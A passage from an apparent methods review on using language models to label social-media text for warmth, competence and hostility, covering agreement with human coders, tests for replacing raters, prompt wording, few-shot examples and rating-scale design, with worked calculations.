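| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.55% | 97.04% |
| GPT-4o | 86.55% | 65.19% |
| o3-mini | 83.64% | 72.96% |

Dropping the disputed items makes the test easier because it leaves only the text that people found clear. The effect may be modest here. The percentages are consistent with 275 retained items for warmth and 270 for competence, which would mean that the two annotators agreed on about 92% and 90% of the 300 items. A model can match at most one of the two annotators on a disputed item, so over all 300 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average agreement with an individual annotator would be between 90% and 95% for warmth and between 87% and 92% for competence. That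 is a strong result, about as good as a second person, but it is not the same as 97% accuracy.

GPT-4o's exact accuracy on competence was 65% on this test but 34% on W&C-Sent. The gap must come from the tasks. Wang and colleagues gave strict rules for what counted as a statement about a group, and the reasoning often contained such statements outright. The posts in W&C-Sent are full of sarcasm and hints, and the scale has seven points. A high score on one kind of text is therefore poor evidence that a model will do well on another. Doing well on one dimension also doesn't reliably predict doing well on the other, since GPT-4o scored higher than o3-mini on warmth but lower on competence.

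### Agreement across 14 political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in the 14 tasks they had rebuilt from published studies. The tasks included judging whether a text discusses taxes or uses moral language. They deliberately included one hard task, which was judging whether a text describes climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts as the three researchers, using the same codebooks.

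The three coders were PhD students with training in political science. They did not practise on the tasks or discuss difficult texts, so they had the same written information as the models. The paper acknowledges that members of a trained coding team would probably have agreed with each other more often, which would have set a higher standard for the models.

| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
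|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a person (all models except Mistral-7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' match with one person when the other two people agree | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two people disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when all three people agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| The same when the people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

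The last two rows use an index equal to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". It is 0 when all 13 agree, 0.26 when two differ from the other 11, and close to its maximum of 0.5 when they split seven to six.

On these tasks, recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and the models tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that people did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a model and a person is often a sign of an ambiguous text or rule, so researchers should not automatically count it as the model's mistake.

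The models' apparent advantage on the harder tasks may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the tasks, which was by how well the three people agreed on these same 100 texts. If the three people happened to agree unusually poorly on a task, it would fall into the lower group and reduce the human figure there, without necessarily affecting the models' figure as much.

The researchers drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, so the wording might have suited language models. They repeated the comparison on three more tasks using codebooks that other researchers had written. One task was to judge whether a sentence expresses nostalgia. The original coders' agreement with one another was 0.56, while GPT-5.5's agreement with them was 0.54 and that of Gemma 3-27B, an open-weight model, was 0.57. Weaker models did not always reach the human level of agreement.

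Paid online workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did. The researchers recruited 165 workers, assigned each to one task, and gave them 20 texts, half of which the models had agreed on most and half least. On two of the tasks, subject specialists labelled the same texts. On the texts the models had agreed on most, the models matched the specialists 90% of the time and the workers 68%. On the texts the models had agreed on least, the workers matched the specialists more often than the models did, 66% to 56%, but there were only 20 such texts.

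### Do these findings extend to warmth and competence?

The 14 tasks were all yes-or-no questions, mostly about a text's topic. None was about how warm or competent a text makes someone appear. The closest was whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and people agreed almost perfectly on that. A trust rating requires the annotator to identify one target, infer what the writer thinks of that target, and judge how strongly the writer thinks it.

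The W&C-Sent results fit the pattern only loosely. Human raters agreed most on trust, less on sociability and least on competence. GPT-4o was weakest on competence, consistent with the pattern, but did no better on trust than on sociability. Three dimensions are too few to establish a trend. A proper test would compare each model with individual raters rather than with their average, and check whether the models disagree with one another on the same posts as the raters do.

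Models may also agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on replies to hateful posts. Experts had scored the replies on qualities such as coherence and aggressiveness. When the models chose the more coherent of two replies, one pair of models reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts.

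When the models scored replies one at a time, the best agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.19, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This could happen if a model put replies in roughly the right order but used different parts of the scale. The experts gave 95% of replies a coherence score of 1 or 2 out of 5, so a model that gave 3s more readily would miss many of their scores.

Alali and colleagues mostly tested older models than the political science study did, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Newer models might do better. But warmth and competence ratings are more like graded judgements of quality than like topic labels, so Alali and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that Nakamura and colleagues' findings apply to those ratings.

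The result also shows why researchers should check a random sample by hand, not only the texts on which models disagree. If the models misread a text in the same way, they will agree on its label, and researchers can catch the error only through the random sample.

### A test for replacing a rater

These figures don't show how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a rule for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The rule compares the model with each human rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard.

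1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts, and so does the model.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures, for each text, how far that person's label is from the remaining people's labels. The researcher then measures the same distance for the model's label.
3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, ρ(model), and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model, ρ(person). Ties count towards both.
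4. A statistical test checks whether ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For numerical ratings, the distance from the other raters is the root mean squared error:

distance = √( sum of squared differences from the remaining ratings / number of remaining ratings )

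Suppose three people rate the mayor post −3, −2 and −1 for trust, and the model rates it −2. Without the person who chose −3, the ratings are −2 and −1. The model's distance from these is √((0² + 1²) / 2) = 0.71 and the person's is √((1² + 2²) / 2) = 1.58, so the model is closer. The model is also closer than the person who chose −1, and ties with the one who chose −2.

Suppose that over 100 posts the model is closer than one of these people on 40, the person is closer on 30, and they tie on 30. Then ρ(model) is 0.70 and ρ(person) is 0.60. With a margin of ε = 0.1, the p-value is about 0.01 before correcting for multiple tests. With no margin, it is about 0.12 and the model does not win. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results.

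Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and method passed on nine of the datasets. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open-weight models of the time.

The rule favors labels near the middle of the panel, which can be a problem when people are divided. Suppose two people rate a post −2 and two rate it +2. When one of the −2 ratings is left out, a model that answers 0 has a distance of 2 from the other three ratings, compared with 3.27 for the person left out. The model scores better than each of the four people, although none of them rated the post 0. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

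The original test also requires the same people to label every text, so it does not suit W&C-Sent, where different posts had different raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and, for each text, a small panel of human labels. It then replaces one label in each panel with the model's and compares alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%.

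For trust in W&C-Sent, human alpha is 0.60, so disagreement is 0.40 and the test allows alpha to fall to about 0.56. For competence, human alpha is 0.30, and the test allows it to fall to about 0.23. The test allows the largest drop where people agree least. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement between people for a model to preserve.

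One study ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure may be somewhat too high if the same items were used both to choose the prompt and to test it. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one dataset still needs to be tested on the next.

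### What a match to the average rater leaves unknown

Both tests concern replacing one rater, but researchers often want to replace a whole panel. A panel's average is more reliable than a single rating, so a model that is only as good as one rater would produce noisier scores than the panel. Averaging repeated runs of the model would not close the gap, because the runs would tend to contain the same misreadings, whereas different people make partly different ones.

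A model can also match the average rater but disagree with a smaller group, such as raters of a particular age or background. Omar and colleagues point out that such a model can pass their test. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires enough ratings from every group and a record of who gave them.

A small average error can also hide a large error for one target. Posts about women make up 19% of W&C-Sent. If a model rated each of them one point too warm and made no other errors, its average error over the whole collection would be only 0.19 points, and its accuracy within one point would still be 100%. Yet a comparison between women and politicians would be wrong by a full point. A fifth of the collection would contain only about seven posts about nonreligious people, too few to reveal even a large error.

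Errors of this kind matter more when they come from a model, because when one model labels 2.86 million posts, its reading affects all of them. The 210 people who rated W&C-Sent each contributed a small share of the scores, so one person's odd reading of posts about women had little effect on the total.

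## Wording the instructions and choosing examples

GPT-4o's exact-match rate of 43% for trust on W&C-Sent comes from a single prompt, in which Ayesh and colleagues asked the model to rate the level of trust that a post's author expresses towards the target. Another researcher using the same codebook might have asked how much the author seems to trust the target, and some labels would probably have changed. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's labels change when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning.

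Running one prompt several times does not measure how much the labels depend on the prompt. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Three runs with the same set-up agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the researchers changed the set-up, for example by sending six tweets in one call or asking for a confidence score, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the majority human label was lower still, at 0.54. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same throughout, so these figures do not include any effect of rewording them.

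### Measuring agreement between prompts

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, treats each version of a prompt as a separate coder and measures how often two versions produce the same label. For prompts i and j and a collection of N texts, the pairwise agreement rate is

PARᵢⱼ = (number of texts with the same label under i and j) / N

For ratings on an ordered scale, Liu gives partial credit for near matches:

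PARᵢⱼ = average over all texts of (1 − |sᵢ − sⱼ| / D)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are a text's scores under the two prompts, and D is the largest possible difference, which is 6 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Suppose three wordings of a trust prompt produce these labels for five posts:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording A** | −2 | 0 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| **Wording B** | −2 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
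| **Wording C** | −3 | 0 | −3 | +1 | −1 |

A and B match on three posts out of five, A and C on four, and B and C on two, so the average exact agreement is 0.60. The average graded agreement is 0.93. The graded figure is high partly because even two sets of random labels on this scale would score about 0.62, compared with 0.14 for exact agreement. Neither rate corrects for chance, so if most posts have the same label, it is better to treat the prompts as coders and calculate kappa or alpha.

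Liu also reports the standard deviation of the agreement rates across all pairs of prompts. A large value suggests that a few odd wordings cause much of the disagreement. A small value means only that all pairs agree at similar rates, which could be low. For example, the standard deviation would be zero if every pair agreed on exactly half the texts.

### How much rewording changes the labels

Liu tested 20 wordings, ten formal and ten conversational, on each of two tasks, with the temperature at 0. In the first task, the model had to identify what type of answer a question calls for, such as a person, a location or a number. In the second, it had to grade the truth of political statements. Closeness, the score for the second task, is 1 for the correct grade and falls in proportion to the distance from it.

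| | Question type: accuracy, worst to best wording | Fact-checking: closeness, worst to best wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.546 to 0.808 | 0.755 to 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.392 to 0.756 | 0.692 to 0.721 |

GPT-4o mini did best when asked to "identify the type of answer the question is expecting" and worst when asked "what kind of answer are they expecting". The gap was 26 percentage points, which few researchers would expect from such similar wording. This figure is from the paper's results tables; the introduction gives a range of 0.61 to 0.90 for question types.

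Liu concludes that wording matters more for tasks that depend on interpretation than for tasks that draw on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The test set had equal numbers of statements at each of six grades, so if the grades are equally spaced, answering "half true" every time would score 0.70 on closeness. Llama 3.1 8B scored barely higher than that. When Liu counted only identical grades, pairs of wordings produced the same grade for 46% to 71% of the statements, no better than GPT-4o mini's average of 71% on question types. Also, the fact-checking prompts defined every grade, but the question-type prompts listed the categories without explaining how an "entity" differs from a "description". Missing definitions could account for much of the sensitivity to wording on the question-type task.

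Neither task involves attitudes, both models are small, and Liu wrote all the wordings alone. The results show that wording can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for a warmth prompt with a full codebook.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked an LLM to judge, as an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They reworded the question in several ways that kept its meaning and ran each version 20 times at temperature 1. The version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 percentage points. Turning verbs into nouns shifted the result by 16.5 points from the original, while swapping in synonyms shifted it by about 3, which could be chance. Changing the question's meaning, by asking which business model was better written, shifted the result by about 13 points.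 Every run compared the same two business models, so the repetitions can show that an effect is real for that pair but not that it would appear for others. The prompt also had no codebook.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026), which compares rewording a definition with replacing it. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled texts for six concepts, including hate speech, terrorism and fake news. Depending on the concept and the model, rewording a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the labels, and replacing it with a competing published definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0%. For every concept and model, replacing the definition changed more labels on average than rewording it did. Some of the changes in Claude's labels may be ordinary variation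 between runs, because the researchers ran it without temperature control.

Hate speech labels changed least when the definition changed, but this is only mildly reassuring for research on hostility. The researchers drew the 600 hate speech texts at random. If few of them were hateful, most would get the same label under any sensible definition, and a change in 3% of all labels could be large relative to the number of texts labeled hateful.

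Comparing different wordings of the same definition is useful when choosing between two codebooks. If two definitions of hostility produce different labels for 8% of posts, and two wordings of one definition produce different labels for 7%, most of the apparent effect of the definition could come from wording.

### Which parts of a prompt help

Nakamura and colleagues divided their prompts into six parts and included or omitted each one, which gave 2⁶ = 64 versions for each of their 14 political science tasks. Seven open-weight models labelled the texts using every version. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each part changed the models' average agreement with the three human coders.

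| Part of the prompt | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Explicit classification rules | +0.031 |
| Standard wording for the labels | +0.016 |
| A role for the model | +0.013 |
| Definition of the topic | about +0.006 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | about +0.006 |
| Description of the original paper and data | +0.003 |

If the effects simply add up, the full prompt would gain about 7.5 percentage points over one with none of these parts. Rules account for two-fifths of that. These are averages over yes-or-no tasks, so a part that is essential for one task and useless for the other 13 would look unimportant. The largest of the seven models was Gemma 3-27B, and stronger models may respond differently. A role can also have a much larger effect when it changes whose judgement the model gives, which is separate from how well the model follows a codebook.

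The small figure for definitions does not show that researchers can leave them out, because rules often repeat what a definition says and a label's name also carries meaning. Mamaev and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues (2026) in which macro-F1, a score that weights every label equally, rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with a fuller codebook. When He and colleagues shuffled the names so they no longer matched the definitions, every method they tested scored below 0.20 on a related measure. The models apparently relied heavily on what the names usually mean.

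A model may apply the everyday meaning of a concept such as competence, which W&C-Sent defines more broadly. To keep the model from treating "competent" as praise, Ayesh and colleagues state in their prompt that villains and dictators can count as competent.

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, also found that the first piece of guidance added to a bare prompt usually improved accuracy the most. Further additions helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with every combination of label descriptions, short notes about the task and labelled examples. The models sorted the titles of bills in the American Congress into policy topics and classified survey answers as emotional or neutral.

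A note in the instructions can clarify a codebook's rule, but it can also bias the results. In the first task, the models kept filing abortion bills under health, so the researchers added a note saying that the codebook puts them under civil rights. In the second task, the note encouraged the model to match the researchers' expectations of how common each label should be. That might raise accuracy, but it would be a mistake in a study measuring how common emotional or hostile texts are, because the researchers' expectations would influence the result.

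### Why agreement can stay level while labels change

Rewording a prompt can change many individual labels even when average agreement with people rises by only one or two points, or not at all. Suppose a prompt's labels match people's on 80 of 100 posts, and a new wording switches 16 of the labels from "hostile" to "not hostile" or the reverse. If eight of the switches correct a mismatch and eight create one, the new labels also match people's on 80 posts.

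Average agreement changes even less if the changed labels are on texts that people disagree about. When three coders agree on a text, changing the model's label moves its agreement with them between 0% and 100%, but when they split two to one, it moves only between 33% and 67%.

Nakamura and colleagues found that labels changed with the prompt more often on texts that people disagreed about. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, GPT-OSS-20B gave the same label under any two of the 64 prompts about 96% of the time on texts where all three people agreed, and 83% of the time where they did not. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern. The exception was Mistral-7B, the weakest model, whose labels changed about equally often on both kinds of text. Since the 64 prompts differ in content as well as wording, these figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone.

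Label changes that leave overall agreement the same can still distort a comparison between groups. If the eight corrected posts in the example above were all about immigrants and the eight new mismatches were all about politicians, the model would become more accurate on posts about immigrants and less accurate on posts about politicians. The effect on statistical conclusions depends on the analysis, which a later section covers.

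*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three open models on tasks that include hate speech, distinguishes harmful texts that a model labels benign from benign texts that it labels harmful. It compares a neutral instruction with versions that mention safety and avoiding harm, describe the model as a labelling function, or allow brief reasoning. Wording that mentions safety could plausibly reduce one kind of error and increase the other, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

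### Voting across prompts

A researcher can run several wordings of a prompt and take the most common label instead of looking for the best wording. Liu tested this on the question-type task. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement was 0.71 between single prompts, nearly 0.9 between votes of five prompts, and about 0.95 between votes of ten. Liu also reports that using ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9%. The improvement in agreement may be somewhat inflated. If Liu drew the groups at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average, and that overlap alone would tend to make them agree.

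Voting works when different wordings lead to different mistakes. Suppose each wording has a 70% chance of producing the right label for a post, independently of the others. A majority vote of five then has an 84% chance. But if the post is a sarcastic compliment and each wording has only a 20% chance, the vote lowers it to 6%. Voting makes the labels more consistent in both cases, so high agreement between votes doesn't mean the labels are accurate. Liu warns that voting can entrench a shared error.

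For a seven-point scale, an average may be better than a vote. If five wordings give −3, −3, −1, −1 and 0, the vote is tied between −3 and −1, while the average is −1.6. The average also uses the distances between the labels. As with human ratings, the individual labels are worth keeping alongside the average.

Voting across models can help for the same reason. In Nakamura and colleagues' data, the majority label of the 13 models agreed with individual people's labels more than the average single model's label did, by about 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. Running ten prompts costs ten times as much as running one, so a researcher with millions of posts might use several prompts on a sample and only one on the rest.

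### The parts of the W&C-Sent prompt

Ayesh and colleagues' prompt contains many of the parts described above, and some specific to social media and to warmth and competence. Some of the purposes in the table are theirs, and the rest are inferred from the prompt's text.

| Part | Purpose | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and typical words | To replace the everyday meaning of "trust" or "competence" with the study's own | The label's ordinary meaning may still have more influence |
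| Reading the post as an average person would | To bring the model's labels closer to the average of a panel | It discourages readings that only some groups would share |
| Notes on sarcasm, irony and exaggeration | To prevent the literal readings that appeared in pilot runs | The model may find irony in sincere posts |
| Note on hashtags | To explain that a hashtag can express an opinion or only mark a topic | The model still has to decide which applies |
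| Description of each target | To specify whom the label is about | A loose description can widen the target |
| One dimension per call | To keep the prompt short and match the raters' procedure | It takes three calls per post |
| Reason before label | To let the written reason influence the label | The answers are longer and cost more |

The researchers did not remove the parts one at a time, so their results cannot show which ones helped. The reason-first format has the most general support, but Nakamura and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning had a small effect.

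Two descriptions that look like paraphrases can permit different labels, as those of the target "women" show. According to the guidelines for human raters, this target will appear with posts about women or related topics such as feminism and sexism. In the model's instructions, "women" *refers to* women or girls "and/or interconnected topics". A human rater would read an attack on feminism and ask what it implies about women. A model that follows its instructions literally could treat feminism itself as the target and label the post as cold towards women.

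The three-label version of the sociability prompt also has a copying error. The sentence that sets the task refers to the degree of *trust* instead of sociability. The rest of the prompt defines sociability and requests labels for it, so most labels may be unaffected, but confirming this would require running a corrected version. Errors like this are easy to miss when a study has a dozen nearly identical prompts.

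### Do labelled examples help?

Ayesh and colleagues tested every model with and without examples and wrote that few-shot prompts "consistently underperform" zero-shot ones. Their tables support this for the three-label task but not for the seven-label task. The table below shows how many of the six models became more or less accurate when the prompt included examples, and the average change in percentage points.

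| | Seven labels: rose / fell | Seven labels: average change | Three labels: rose / fell | Three labels: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2 / 4 | −0.7 | 0 / 6 | −5.0 |
| Sociability | 3 / 3 | +2.0 | 1 / 5 | −7.0 |
| Competence | 4 / 2 | +4.3 | 2 / 3 (one tie) | 0.0 |
| All | 9 / 9 | +1.9 | 3 / 14 (one tie) | −4.0 |

With seven labels, examples raised exact accuracy as often as they lowered it, and the average change was slightly positive. When labels within one point count as correct, accuracy rose in ten cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Many of the changes are so small that they could be due to chance on a test set of about 327 pairs. Among changes in exact accuracy larger than five points, there were six rises and three falls with seven labels, compared with one rise and eight falls with three labels.

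With examples in the prompt, low zero-shot accuracies tended to rise and high ones to fall. On the seven-label task, all six accuracies of 0.22 or lower rose, and six of the seven that were 0.34 or higher fell. GPT-4o, the best zero-shot model on that task, did worse with examples on all three dimensions of both the seven-label and three-label tasks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on competence rose from 0.09 to 0.22. Chance would produce some of this pattern, since unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test and unusually high ones to fall. But a model that already does the task well may also have less to gain from examples and more to lose from misleading ones.

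In the seven-label comparison, the prompts with examples also limited the model's reason to one sentence, while those without examples did not. A short reason leaves less room to interpret a sarcastic post, so the limit might explain some of GPT-4o's losses. The three-label prompts for trust and sociability give stronger evidence that these particular examples reduced accuracy, because the limit was the same with and without examples, and accuracy still fell in 11 of 12 cases when examples were added.

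To find out why, Ayesh and colleagues examined 102 cases in which the few-shot labels from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were far from both the human label and the zero-shot label. Most errors were a drift towards neutral (32 of 39 cases for GPT-4o and 63 for Qwen2.5). The models also read sarcasm literally and labelled ironic posts as neutral, or penalised sarcastic remarks too heavily. Capital letters and exclamation marks seemed to influence the labels more than they should have. Ayesh and colleagues suggest that the examples made the models too cautious about leaving the neutral category.

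The analysis included only cases in which the few-shot label was wrong, so it cannot show how often examples corrected a mistake. On the seven-label task, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose on all three dimensions, so the examples must have corrected more labels than they made wrong.

By contrast, Gunes and colleagues found that configurations with more guidance, including examples, tended to do better, although not every addition helped. Their tasks were to identify a bill's topic and to detect emotional language, and a few clear examples may convey most of the rule for each. They also cite Bosley (2025) on the quality of parliamentary debate, where accuracy improved greatly with the first handful of examples and levelled off at around 25 to 50. Ayesh and colleagues used no more than nine, so their results do not rule out a benefit from a larger or better-chosen set.

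### How examples can shift labels

An example conveys more than the rule it is meant to illustrate. One of the seven-label sociability examples is a post saying that "Hillary's brand of experience" is not needed. The accompanying explanation says that the criticism is about her competence or political experience and that the post doesn't portray her as antisocial, but still gives her a sociability score of −1 because the tone is dismissive. A model that generalises from this will lower every score when a post is disapproving, which is the halo effect that separate dimensions are supposed to avoid. Similarly, a competence example gives a candidate +1 because the writer is excited about campaign merchandise, although the explanation says that the post attributes no concrete abilities to the candidate.

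Examples can also link a label to a target. In the seven-label sociability prompt, the two examples of high sociability and the neutral example are about women, while the three negative examples are about Clinton or religious people. The trust prompt is similar, with women appearing twice at +3, once at 0, and never below 0. The model could learn from these examples that posts about women are warm. A researcher who tested only the few-shot prompt could not tell this pattern from a stereotype the model learned in training.

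The balance of labels among the examples can suggest to the model how often each label should occur. In the three-label trust prompt, two of the five examples are neutral, two positive and one negative. In W&C-Sent as a whole, 6% of the trust labels are neutral and 58% are negative. This mismatch might have contributed to the drift towards neutral, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the three-label sociability prompt has only one neutral example and accuracy fell even further with that prompt. Matching the examples to the true proportions is also risky, because it hints at those proportions to the model, and they may be what the study is trying to measure. Equal numbers of each label are easier to defend when the true proportions are unknown.

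The order of the examples can matter because a language model processes them as one continuous text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021), which Liu cites, found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common among the examples and labels that came near the end of the prompt. Current models may be less susceptible, but the W&C-Sent prompts give little evidence on this because their seven-label examples always run from +3 down to −3. The errors drifted towards neutral, whereas a dominant last label should have pushed them towards −3. Measuring the effect would require testing several orders.

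### Testing the wording on a pilot

A researcher can measure prompt sensitivity on a few hundred posts before labelling the full collection. The following procedure combines recommendations from several of these studies.

1. **Settle the codebook.** There is little point in comparing several wordings of a vague rule.
2. **Write the alternative wordings in advance.** Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five. Liu suggests having several people write them, since one person's versions tend to share the same habits. Someone else should check that each version keeps every rule.
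3. **Check that the model can state the rules.** Mamaev and colleagues gave models a definition without any text to label and asked what it required. On protest and assassination, each model answered at least 48 of 50 questions correctly. A model that passes may still misapply a rule, but one that fails needs a clearer prompt.
4. **Choose examples from outside the pilot and the final test set.** Gunes and colleagues did this in both of their studies. Otherwise the model sees the answers to some of the items that measure its accuracy. Each target should appear with a range of labels, and it is worth preparing a second set and a second order.
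5. **Run every version on the same pilot posts.** Running one version twice shows how much disagreement arises without any change in wording.
6. **Report the whole spread.** This includes the average and lowest agreement between versions, each version's agreement with people, and the average score that each version gives every target.
7. **Read the posts whose labels change.** If people also disagree about them, the codebook may need another rule. After a revision, the test should start again with new posts.

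If the versions of the prompt produce similar labels, the researcher can use the one chosen in advance. If they don't, and a clearer codebook doesn't help, combining their labels is safer than picking the version with the highest score. Suppose each of 20 versions would match people's labels on 70% of posts in the long run. On a pilot of 100 posts, the highest-scoring version would reach about 79% by luck if the versions' errors were independent. Real prompts share many errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but the top score would still be too high. A researcher who picks the top-scoring version should measure its accuracy again on posts that weren't used to choose it.

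## Choosing the rating scale and the order of questions

A prompt must also specify how the model should answer. A researcher measuring hostility could ask for a whole number from 1 to 5, a decimal from −1 to +1, a phrase such as "slightly hostile", or answers to ten questions about insults, threats and so on. Scale sensitivity is how much the labels change when only the rating scale changes. Researchers can convert scores from one numerical scale to another with simple arithmetic, but the converted scores are comparable only if the model uses both scales in the same way.

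### What zero means

A scale from −3 to +3 suits warmth because a post can make Mayor Reyes appear warm, cold or neither, and 0 means neither. Hostility runs only from none to extreme, so on the same scale it is unclear what −3 would mean, and 0 could stand for either no hostility or a moderate amount.

A researcher can give a hostility scale an opposite pole, as Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did for hate speech in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Their levels run from −2 for supportive messages, through 0 for neutral ones, to +5 for calls for genocide. A friendly post then scores below a neutral one, although neither is hostile. Friendly posts would offset hateful ones in an average, which may not suit a study of abuse.

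Negative numbers also affect how people answer. In a survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991), fewer people chose the lower half of a scale when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although both scales had the same end labels. People took negative numbers to mean the presence of an opposite quality, and low positive numbers to mean the absence of the quality being rated.

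### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested whether language models are sensitive to the scale too. They made 16 scales by combining whole numbers or decimals, a range of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and signed or unsigned numbers. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used every scale to rate 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

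To compare scores from different scales, the researchers converted each one to a number between 0 and 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the model's score, and a and b are the lowest and highest points on the scale. They also divided the range from 0 to 1 into three equal parts, which for toxicity stood for not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic.

Suppose a model rates a mildly rude comment 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Then z = 0.3, and the comment falls in the "not toxic" third. On a scale from −5 to +5, the model might treat 0 as "not toxic" and answer +2. Then z = (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.7, which puts the same comment in the "extremely toxic" third. A harmless comment would move from z = 0 to z = 0.5 if the model answered 0 on both scales.

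The table shows the average effect of changing one feature and keeping the other two fixed.

| Feature changed | Average change in z | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Toxicity, the only one of the three concepts with a single pole, was by far the most sensitive to the scale. Changing one feature of the scale moved 29% to 40% of comments into a different category, depending on the feature, compared with 13% to 15% of texts for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Changing the sign had the largest effect on toxicity. On signed decimal scales, 47% to 52% of comments landed in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on unsigned ones. The prompt had told the models to give the lowest score to a comment with no toxicity, yet they seem to have treated 0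 as "not toxic". Jo and colleagues therefore recommend an unsigned scale for any concept with one pole, with the lowest number meaning the quality is absent. They tested only one such concept, so something else about toxicity may have contributed.

Rounding explains part of the effect of switching between decimals and whole numbers. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to a three-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, and the observed change was 0.146. But rounding to a 21-point scale would move them by about 0.013 and put less than 2% of texts in another category, while the observed change was 0.078 and nearly a fifth of texts changed category. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the rest, since the three open models ran at a temperature of 1, but the comparison doesn't include repeated runs on the same scale that would measure this variation.

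More detailed instructions did not make the scores more stable. With a rubric for each concept, the model scored several components, such as insults, profanity and threats for toxicity, before giving an overall score. The average change in z with the rubric was within 0.007 of the change without it. The instability therefore seems to come from how the models turn a judgement into a number.

More reasoning helped the three open models slightly. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points when the sign changed and by 1.1 percentage points when the format changed. The share did not fall on average when the number of points on the scale changed, and for Qwen3.8 27B it rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

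Verbal answers might avoid the confusion about zero, since a model is unlikely to treat "no hostility" as a midpoint. Jo and colleagues did not test this because they asked only for numbers. The W&C-Sent prompts used verbal labels of this kind.

### How many points to use

A scale with too few points loses information about degree. With three-point whole-number scales, the models' sentiment scores in Jo and colleagues' data had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, the lowest of any design. The best scales reached 0.95. But a model may not use the extra points on a longer scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) had models rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B rated most of them 1 or 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models' ratings tend to be multiples of 5 or 10.

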